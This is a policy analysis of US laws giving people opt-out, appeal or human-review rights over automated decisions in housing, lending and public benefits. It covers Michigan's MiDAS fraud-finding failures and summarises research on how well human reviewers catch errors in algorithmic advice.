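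One stated purpose of Connecticut's Senate Bill 4 was to give consumers "additional rights concerning certain profiling decisions" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). But the enacted text, *Public Act No. 26-64* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), leaves the list of profiling rights essentially unchanged. *Third Time’s the Charm*, an account of the changes by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, mentions no new profiling right.

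Connecticut also added a requirement that companies that profile people to make these decisions assess the impact of that profiling, even if no one asks them to. Epstein Becker Green's *Connecticut Overhauls Its Data Privacy Act* dates this duty from 1 August 2026. Colorado dropped a similar duty from its AI law.

### California's opt-out and human appeal

Of the four, only California's regulations bring a human reviewer into the process, and they let the business choose when. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a business to offer an opt-out when software will "substantially replace" human decision-making in a significant decision, unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The other exceptions concern admissions, hiring and the allocation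 of work and pay, so a landlord or lender that doesn't offer an opt-out has to offer the appeal.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's original draft extended the opt-out to workplace and educational profiling, public surveillance and the training of software, according to the law firm Coblentz. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft created rights "absent from the statutory text" and asked the agency to limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement. The final rules largely do so, and the agency defended the definition by calling decisions without human involvement "a higher-risk use" of the technology.

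Before collecting data, or using existing data for this new purpose, the business must explain in plain language what decision the software will make, what kinds of data affect its output and how the business uses that output. A stated purpose of "to make a significant decision" is too vague. If the business offers an opt-out, it must also describe how it will make the decision for people who opt out. This improves on Virginia's act because applicants can compare the two processes before choosing.

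The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and a cookie banner does not count as one. The business cannot make the applicant create an account or verify their identity, although it may ask for enough information to find the right file. If an applicant opts out before processing begins, the business must not use the software on their application. If processing has already started, the business has 15 business days to stop and must tell its vendors to stop too. The rules do not require the business to withdraw a refusal the software has already produced.

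To offer an appeal instead, the business must:

- appoint a reviewer who understands the software's output and has authority to change the decision
- have that reviewer analyse the output and any other relevant information, and consider whatever the person submits
- explain clearly how to appeal, and keep the process easy and short
- confirm the appeal within 10 business days and answer it within 45 calendar days, or within 90 if it explains the delay

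The duty to consider whatever the person submits is the most valuable of these. It would have required someone to look at Louis's references. But the regulations do not require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision, and they do not suspend the decision during the appeal. They also lack the instruction in Colorado's statute not to default to the software's output.

The notice of the right to appeal also comes early, when the business collects applicants' data and most of them expect to succeed. The regulations do not require a reminder with the refusal. Applicants can ask how the software processed their data and what it produced, but the business has another 45 days to answer. An applicant who waits for that explanation before appealing could wait 90 days in total, even if the business meets both deadlines.

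| State | Before the decision | After the decision | Must a person review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Opt out of profiling | No specific right to challenge a profiling result | No |
| Connecticut | Opt out of profiling for "any automated decision" | If feasible, question the result, learn the reason and see the data; re-evaluation in housing | No |
| Minnesota | Opt out of profiling for automated decisions | Question the result, learn the reason and see the data; re-evaluation if the data was wrong | No |
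| California, from 2027 | Opt out, unless an exception applies | Appeal, if the business offers it instead of an opt-out | Yes, on appeal |

### Opting out beforehand or appealing afterwards

An opt-out is most useful to people who already know that software will misjudge them. Monica Douglas had an eviction to explain, so she had a reason to want a person to read her application first. Many applicants are probably more like Louis, who had no such reason until the application was refused.

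Opt-outs and appeals also create different work for the business. Staff handling opt-outs spend much of their time on people the software would have accepted, while staff handling appeals review only decisions that applicants believe were wrong. Suppose a landlord receives 10,000 applications a year and its software refuses 3,000 of them. If 2% of applicants opt out, staff have to decide 200 cases from the beginning, and the software would have accepted about 140 of those applicants. If 10% of the refused applicants appeal, staff have to review 300 refusals. These rates are invented, but the pattern should hold unless people who opt out are much more likely than others to be refused.

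Opt-outs may therefore be cheaper for a business that expects few of them, even though each one takes longer to handle. The business also has a reason to make the alternative process unattractive. The regulations forbid retaliation and require the business to describe that process, but they set no standard for how well or how quickly it must work. A landlord could truthfully tell applicants that manual decisions take three weeks, and most applicants would then choose the software.

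It is also unclear whether the landlord can still use the score after an applicant opts out. California's coverage test excludes decisions by a trained clerk who weighs the score with the rest of the file and can disagree with it. The landlord could therefore argue that opting out only gives the applicant a human decision-maker, who may still consider the score.

Opting out still has two advantages over an appeal. A human reviewer who decides from the start has not seen an automated refusal and so has no earlier decision to defend. Opting out also comes before the harm, whereas a successful appeal may come too late for the applicant to get the apartment.

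A drafter who can include only one of these rights should choose the appeal, with a much shorter deadline for housing, but offering both would be better. Few people are likely to use the opt-out, so keeping it should add little burden, and those who do use it may have good reasons. California instead lets the business choose which right to offer, although the applicant is the one who knows whether their record needs explaining.

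California's rules will provide some evidence about how people use these rights. Businesses that handle the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year must publish how many requests they received, granted and denied, both to opt out of automated decisions and to access information about them. The figures for 2027, the first full year of compliance, are due by 1 July 2028. The requirement doesn't cover appeals, so a large lender that offers appeals instead of an opt-out need not publish how many it received or how many succeeded. A state that wants to compare the two approaches should require figures on both opt-out requests and appeals.

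### Exemptions for credit, insurance and small firms

Connecticut's act names seven kinds of decision, but its exemptions remove much of what the list appears to cover:

| Decision the act names | What the act exempts |
|---|---|
| Financial and lending services | Many regulated banks and credit unions; data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act; activity that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates |
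| Insurance | Insurers, their affiliates and agents |
| Health care | Organisations and health information covered by HIPAA |
| Education | Colleges and universities; student records covered by FERPA |
| Criminal justice | State and local government bodies |
| Employment | Data about applicants, employees and contractors in that role |
| Housing | Use of consumer reports that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates |

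Connecticut's privacy law used to exempt every financial institution subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. The 2025 amendments replaced that exemption with narrower ones for banks, other regulated firms and data covered by the federal act. An online lender that is not a bank may now have to comply with the state law for its marketing data, but the information in a loan application will probably remain exempt. The federal act governs how financial companies share and protect that information, but it does not give a refused borrower the right to question the decision.

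The exemption for consumer reports could also defeat much of Connecticut's special right in housing, because a landlord who buys a tenant-screening report could argue that the right to a new decision does not apply. The right is more likely to help a tenant whose landlord scores its own rent records, as in a lease renewal. If the legislature wanted to help people in Louis's position, it should have stated that the housing right also applies to screening reports, though federal law might not allow that.

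California's regulations also leave out insurance. In one of their examples, a woman named Sloane sends her insurer information about a fire at her home. Because the insurer uses it to service her policy, the information falls under the state's insurance law instead of the privacy act. She therefore has no right under the regulations to opt out of software that assesses her claim, or to appeal its decision. The privacy act also exempts data covered by Gramm-Leach-Bliley, so the regulations will probably apply to much less lending than their wording suggests.

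Size thresholds exclude many of the remaining businesses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act (VCDPA)*, Virginia's law covers only companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or of 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling data. Minnesota's main threshold is also 100,000 consumers, according to CCIA's *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024). These thresholds make more sense for advertising, where a small company's files pose a limited risk, than for housing, where a refusal from a landlord with forty apartments hurts an applicant as much as one from a national chain.

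Connecticut has partly fixed this by lowering its threshold to 35,000 consumers and removing the minimum entirely for companies that sell personal data or process sensitive data for anything beyond completing a payment. Sensitive data now includes Social Security numbers, which landlords often collect to screen tenants. A landlord with only a few apartments could therefore fall under the act just because its application form asks for a Social Security number.

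## Oversight duties for government agencies that decide benefits

State privacy acts generally exempt government agencies, even though people who need unemployment benefits or Medicaid have nowhere else to apply. Some states have passed separate laws on how agencies use software. Such laws need to prevent what happened in Michigan, where, between 2013 and 2015, the unemployment agency used a computer system to automatically accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud.

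### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live on 1 October 2013. The Unemployment Insurance Agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). One contractor also recommended automation to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because employees thought such findings too harsh on claimants (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*).

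Under Michigan law, a fraud finding requires an overpayment that the claimant caused through an intentional and material misstatement or omission. The court describes how MiDAS reached one:

1. The software compared benefit records with the quarterly wages that employers reported. If an employer had not listed wages by week, the software divided the total equally among the 13 weeks of the quarter.
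2. If someone appeared to have received wages and benefits in the same quarter, the software flagged the claim and sent a questionnaire.
3. It ran the answers through "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found fraud by default.
4. It sent notices demanding repayment, a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and interest of 1% a month.
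5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then started taking tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Dividing the wages equally produced false evidence. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden $500 of income in each week of unemployment. The notice to Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, listed exactly $733.45 in wages for every week from early April to late June 2014. (Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method rather than a proven mistake.)

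The questionnaire could not establish intent either. Claimants answered whether they had intentionally given false information, then chose from a list of reasons for believing they were entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" received a fraud finding, even if they had just denied intentionally giving false information.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. The software searched up to six years of old claims and used whatever address it had on file. Emails told claimants to check their online accounts but did not mention fraud, and people who had stopped claiming years earlier had little reason to keep checking. Some claimants did neglect their messages, and the court notes that one plaintiff regularly deleted the agency's emails.

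The debts could be large. A disabled veteran who had received $8,946 in benefits owed another $43,846 in penalties, according to the veteran's former lawyer, Rachael Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*. Carr reports that others lost their homes or went bankrupt.

### What people found when they rechecked the cases

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later had employees recheck the old ones. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for cases that nobody had appealed:

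| How the agency first decided the case | Cases rechecked | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed nearly 70% of the fraud findings and owed $20.8 million in refunds, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned* (2017).

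Accounts of MiDAS often give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from the first batch of 22,427 cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state upheld 1,462 of them, according to Michigan Public's *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud* (2017). The final figure of 85% is better for automated findings, but neither rate applies to every case MiDAS handled.

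The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. Wrongly finding fraud in those cases was still a serious error, because intent turned a repayment into a penalty of up to four times the amount.

The 44% figure matters most for anyone drafting a human-review law, because it shows that adding an employee was far from enough. The agency explained why partway through the review, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Of the cases with some staff involvement that it had reversed by then, 72% involved wages averaged over a quarter. An investigator who trusted those averages would have seen what looked like good evidence of unreported work.

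Investigators may still have prevented some errors, since decisions involving them were reversed about half as often as those the computer made alone. But the two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure how much the investigators helped.

Employees could also decide cases using the same logic trees as the software. The district court's account of Michelle Davison's case shows how little their involvement could protect a claimant. Employees' names appeared beside almost every step in her file, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved it. But the agency had sent the questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. She phoned to give a new address, at a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. She won a late appeal in 2017.

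In Hyon Pak's case, an employee swore that she had made the decision, but the system's log labeled the final steps "batch", meaning that the change was automatic. Those steps happened about four hours after an employee opened the file. Without the log, a court would have had only the employee's sworn statement.

The state has also given different figures for how many decisions were automatic. In the litigation, it estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have resulted from "auto-adjudication". In its 2017 review, it attributed 64% of the unappealed cases to the computer. The court noted that the parties used the term "auto-adjudication" inconsistently. A statute that requires agencies to report automated decisions should therefore define such decisions by who or what completed each step.

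### Bauserman and the federal lawsuits

In December 2014, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested on time. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearing office sent it back. In June 2015, before anyone had resolved the protest, the agency took his tax refund. Three months later it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

The Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. The unemployment act let claimants appeal decisions about benefits, but Bauserman wanted compensation for the way the agency had taken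 his property. Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to damages.

The court ruled only on whether the lawsuit could proceed. It did not decide whether MiDAS had violated due process, and it did not require the agency to use human reviewers. The case ended in a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

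The claimants did less well in federal court. The district judge found strong evidence that MiDAS "failed to satisfy rudimentary due process requirements", but refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. Some people had received confusing notices, others none, and the amount of human involvement varied. When a badly designed system harms thousands of people in slightly different ways, each may therefore have to sue separately.

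In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The four plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and the agency had sent notices and offered appeals before it took any money. No earlier case clearly showed that this was unconstitutional, and the court did not decide whether it was.

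### Why the right to a hearing was not enough

Federal law already gives people who lose benefits a human decision-maker if they appeal. States must offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. Medicaid and food assistance have similar rules, and Medicaid services usually continue if the person asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect. These rights apply the principle of *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

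In Michigan, a claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appellate commission and finally the courts. The judges did catch errors. Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, as Michigan Public (2016) reported.

But of the fraud cases the agency counted from the period, appeals resolved only 4,955, or about 7%. In the other 62,784, the person never appealed. People who appealed probably had stronger cases than average, but the later review shows that most of the others had received wrong findings too.

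Kohl explains why so few appealed. Notices went to old addresses, and a finding became final after 30 days even if the person had never received it. After that, a hearing officer could not consider whether the accusation was true. The notices did not mention that claimants could appeal late if they had a good reason. People who had lost their jobs could rarely afford a lawyer. Michigan's amended appeal rules apply from 17 July 2026, but the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* still has a 30-day limit.

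Federal law required a person to be involved before any appeal as well. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor concluded that Michigan had broken federal law by finding intentional misrepresentation without having staff assess the claimant's credibility and intent. Michigan's agency had switched off automatic findings three months earlier, so the federal ruling did not prevent any of them. Kohl cites federal guidance from 2023 that also bars states from using such systems to make determinations without human review.

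In an article on automated welfare fraud detection, Gilman argues that due process, privacy and anti-discrimination law do not protect people well enough. In Michigan, at least, the law on paper was better than the results suggest. A right to an impartial hearing is of little use to people who do not know they have been accused, and a federal standard has little effect if nobody checks compliance for two years.

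### Michigan's 2016 law

Michigan's legislature changed the law with no votes against it, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016). The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016) bars the agency from basing a fraud finding solely on a "computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must first "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional.

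If the clause were the only requirement, an employee could easily comply formally by studying the averaged wages, agreeing with the computer and calling the decision independent. To address this, the act also requires the agency, for benefit years from May 2017, to have weekly wage information from the employer before it can find fraud based on unreported earnings.

This rule is probably as valuable as the human reviewer. It applies however careful the reviewer is, and an auditor can check compliance by looking for one document in each file. Other states could adopt a similar rule by identifying the fact their software most often infers and requiring direct evidence of it.

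The act also shortened the time limit for fraud findings from six years to three, which reduces the chance that a notice goes to an old address. The legislature later cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment, according to Kohl.

A separate settlement in federal court, *Zynda v. Arwood*, dealt with problems before and after the decision. Under the terms listed in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency must send fraud findings by post as well as email, try to contact claimants, and delay collection while an appeal is pending, which would have protected Bauserman's tax refund.

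### Idaho's unexplained Medicaid budgets

In Michigan, the people reviewing cases could at least have discovered that the wages were averages, but people on Medicaid in Idaho could not see the formula the state used to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many of these adults needed help to live at home. When some budgets fell sharply in 2011, families asked why, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula on the grounds that it was a trade secret.

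The families sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, which violated due process. The judge also found the notices and the appeal process inadequate. The state had to correct the formula, keep testing it, and explain reductions well enough for people to challenge them.

This goes further than ordering a human to review each budget. A hearing officer who has only the formula's result cannot tell whether the budget is too low because the person's needs changed or because the formula is wrong. The state has to explain the result first, and someone with statistical training has to check the tool.

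### What happened to New York's duty

New York came close to having the country's broadest rule. As first enacted in December 2024, N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402 barred agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance unless the systems were under "continued and operational meaningful human review". It also covered systems that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare, and applied to contractors acting for an agency.

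The definitions in *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 401* included systems that apply "predefined rules or machine learning algorithms". That wording would have covered MiDAS, which relied on if-then rules. A drafter should copy it, because an agency could argue that a law limited to "artificial intelligence" does not cover simple rules.

The duty was less clear because it required human review of the "system", which might have meant checking every decision or only supervising the software. A claimant had no express right to ask for a review.

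The February 2025 amendments removed the human review requirement before it took effect. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* explains that the amendments replaced it with a duty to publish a list of the automated tools that agencies use for employment decisions. The state must also keep an inventory of AI systems that affect the public. Some online copies of the law are misleading, such as a July 2025 copy of New York State's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, which still refers to meaningful human review although the section that required it now concerns disclosure.

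New York enacted a second law on agencies' automated decisions on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025). An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *S. 7599--B*, defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control" by people who understand the system's risks and limitations. Less than three weeks after enactment, the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9487* (2026) proposed repealing the law's new article and extending the disclosure of employment tools to local governments, schools and public universities. The repeal took effect in February 2026, so neither law still requires human review of agencies' benefit decisions.

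### New Hampshire, Montana, Kentucky and Texas

New Hampshire and Montana require a person to review particular decisions, while Kentucky and Texas rely more on central supervision of the systems.

New Hampshire's HB 1688 (2024) applies only to irreversible outcomes, which is a weak test for benefits decisions. Under such a rule, Michigan's officials could have argued that their fraud findings were exempt because an agency can reverse a finding and refund the money, even though some claimants lost their homes. A better test would be whether a decision could cause lasting harm before an appeal ends.

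Montana's HB 178 (2025), which covers state and local government, has no such limit and so avoids that problem. But it does not specify what evidence the reviewer must read, so an official who approved averaged wages could claim to have complied.

Kentucky's SB 4 (2025) puts the state's technology office and a governance committee in charge of policies for high-risk AI systems, including those that play a substantial part in consequential decisions. Agencies must disclose when they use such systems to make decisions about people, and tell those people how to appeal. This could help claimants who would not otherwise know that software was involved, if the disclosure reaches them.

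Texas's SB 1964 (2025) covers state agencies and local governments. Its stricter rules apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which make consequential decisions on their own or are a controlling factor in those decisions. Agencies must follow minimum standards and assess the systems' risks, and a state code of ethics must address human oversight. The act does not require a person to review every denial. An agency might argue that its software is not a "controlling factor" if an employee signs the decision.

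| Law | Systems covered | What a person must do | Can the affected individual invoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2016 | Computer-identified discrepancies in unemployment fraud cases | Examine the facts and decide independently before any finding | Automatic; the usual appeals also apply |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 | State agencies' AI, for irreversible outcomes | Review the output before it takes effect | Automatic; no separate right to request review |
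| Montana HB 178 | State and local government AI that affects rights, duties or privileges | Review the output, with power to reject or change it | Automatic; no separate right to request review |
| Kentucky SB 4 | State agencies' high-risk AI | Supervise systems under central policies | Through the appeal options the agency discloses |
| Texas SB 1964 | State and local "heightened scrutiny" AI | Supervise systems under state standards | No right to have a person redo the decision |
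| New York | Neither 2024 nor 2025 duty survives | Nothing | No |

Virginia's 2025 law on AI in criminal justice requires a human decision-maker to be involved in decisions such as bail, sentencing and parole, but it does not cover benefits.

### California's stalled bill

California's SB 1248, which stalled in May 2026, would have required a person to review any software output suggesting that someone was ineligible before an agency denied or stopped a service. The output could not have been the sole basis for a denial unless state or federal law expressly allowed it. The agency would also have had to periodically check the outputs, or a statistically valid sample of them, for accuracy.

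The bill left a gap by letting software determine whether an application met minimum eligibility thresholds. It is reasonable for software to check for a missing signature, but riskier for it to apply an income limit, because it may have the wrong income. The separate requirement to review adverse outputs would probably have applied, but the bill should have made that explicit.

Public employees' unions opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026). The committee also notes that California had asked more than 200 agencies to report any high-risk automated systems they used or planned to use, and that none reported one.

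That result is hard to believe for a state of California's size, though the law's definition may partly explain it. The definition covers software that assists or replaces "human discretionary" decisions, so an agency might leave out a system that applies fixed eligibility rules. An oversight duty will not accomplish much if each agency decides for itself whether it has any systems to oversee. The law could instead require agencies to list every system that can stop, reduce or deny a benefit, whatever technology it uses.

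### Supervising the system or reviewing each case

Michigan could have stopped its wage-averaging errors faster by supervising the whole system than by reviewing individual cases. Before launch, the agency could have compared the software's averages with weekly payroll records from employers for a few hundred old claims, which would have made the mistake obvious. Reviewing cases one at a time hides such a pattern because each investigator sees only a claimant who seems to have worked while collecting benefits.

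Supervisors could also have noticed the problem after launch. Kohl reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Mail kept coming back as undeliverable. Someone should have rechecked a sample of cases in response to either fact, though neither proves that a particular person was innocent.

Case review was still necessary to determine intent, because even with perfect wage data, MiDAS could not have determined whether someone lied or misunderstood the form. A statistical test might show that most people who fail to answer a questionnaire are innocent, but an employee would still have to speak to the claimant, or at least look for evidence of intent, before accusing anyone. Case review would therefore have prevented the default findings, as long as the employee had to do more than confirm that nobody had replied.

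Having people review MiDAS's fraud findings would not have been very expensive. The system produced about 3,000 findings a month. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken around 1,500 hours a month, or about ten full-time employees. Careful investigations would have taken longer, but even forty employees might have cost less than the refunds, the settlement and years of litigation.

An agency that decides benefits should have both duties, with different people responsible for them. Caseworkers should decide whether the evidence supports a particular denial. A separate team, or the state's auditor, should test the software and the caseworkers' decisions together, since the 44% reversal rate came from a process that included both.

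The supervising team also needs the power to stop the system. Kohl says that Michigan knew what MiDAS was doing and let it continue, and the agency did not switch off automatic findings until four months after claimants sued. A statute could set a maximum error rate for sampled denials. An agency that exceeded it would have to suspend automated findings, pause collection and recheck the affected cases without waiting for anyone to appeal.

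## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Every human-review law depends on reviewers catching errors, but Michigan's investigators confirmed thousands of fraud findings that the state later reversed. Researchers have tested how well people check software's advice in courts, hospitals, hiring and child protection. In most studies, people followed bad advice too often, though they improved decisions in some settings where they had information the software lacked.

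### Ben Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

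Green's main objection is that people are bad at reviewing automated recommendations. They accept wrong ones, reject right ones and struggle to tell the two apart. Policies that call for meaningful oversight generally require a reviewer who has authority to override the software, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that these requirements help. Judges already have authority to override the software, and they often use it to detain people the software recommends releasing. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the software's output.

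None of the 41 policies defined meaningful oversight. Colorado's 2026 law defines it, but the definition includes all three of these elements, so Green's doubts apply to that law too.

Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame away from bad systems. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system. A rule that holds one reviewer responsible for each decision can protect the executive who bought the software from blame.

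Green would instead make an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would have to approve the plan before the agency could start using the algorithm.

The argument about cover is hard to answer and is a good reason to put duties on the deployer as well as the reviewer. The argument about ability is less complete, because much of Green's evidence comes from people predicting something uncertain, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer of a benefits or insurance decision can often look up a fact instead, such as what someone earned in a particular week, and people may be much better at that.

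### Earlier studies of judges, call screeners and radiologists

Research from before 2025 gave mixed results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if the decision turned out badly. The same incentive could hurt a rejected rental applicant, because a reviewer who overrules the software will look responsible if the rent goes unpaid.

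*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied about 60 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, and overrode 18% of the recommendations. The paper estimates that the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with each judge's release rate unchanged.

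Judges varied widely around that average. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

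Child welfare screeners did better at catching errors. When a glitch caused one agency's tool to show wrong risk scores for some calls, the screeners were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were much smaller in the screeners' decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong.

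### Recent experiments with bad advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They recruited online participants in the United States and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 of them. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that chose that person.

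Without AI advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. Their choices then moved almost exactly with the recommendations. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates for a high-status job:

| AI recommendations | Chance of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
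| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were swayed by some of them.

These participants had no job at stake, and they lost nothing by following the advice because all four candidates were suitable. The experiment shows that a reviewer can make a string of defensible choices that add up to discrimination, but it does not show that people would approve an obviously bad decision. The pattern is not visible in a single file, so an employer would have to look for it across many decisions.

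Professionals also had difficulty catching biased advice in a European Commission experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. The fair system reduced gender bias in the results but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025), so in this case fixing the software helped more than relying on human reviewers.

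Doctors also follow wrong advice even when they know about the risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation. The trial was small, but it tested trained professionals who were free to ignore the software, and many human-review laws require roughly that kind of reviewer.

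The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. An insurer could create the same problem by letting reviewers confirm a denial with one click but making them write a paragraph to reverse it. Requiring a paragraph for either decision would remove this incentive to confirm denials.

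Warning reviewers about the 
particular case may help. In a 2026 follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six patients with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. The advice again contained three planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and the red, amber or green rating that three other AI models had given each recommendation. This group scored significantly higher than the other half.

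The warning can only work if the other models don't make the same mistake. Colorado's ban on AI assistance in human reviews might also prevent a company from using such a warning. That would be a pity, though a company could easily abuse an exception by letting the second model make the decision.

Software can also check a person's decision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a food assistance system in which a caseworker decides before seeing any advice from a language model, which then checks the file and can point to specific mistakes. This is only a simulation, and staff might still fail to correct an error that the model rightly flagged.

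### Two field trials in which people used scores well

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with real families in which social workers made better decisions with an algorithm's help. Teams of about five workers in one US county had to decide, within minutes, which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could consult or ignore a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. The trial covered 4,681 observations.

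Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, describes a second trial with similar results. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors with access to a risk score directed more services and foster care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

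Both trials compared people who decided with a score to people who decided without one. A legislature considering a human-review law needs to know how software with a reviewer compares with software alone. Grimon and Mills could not test software alone, because letting it decide was neither legal nor practical. They estimated instead that workers with the tool would probably do better than the tool alone. This estimate supports human review, but it is weaker evidence than the 21% figure.

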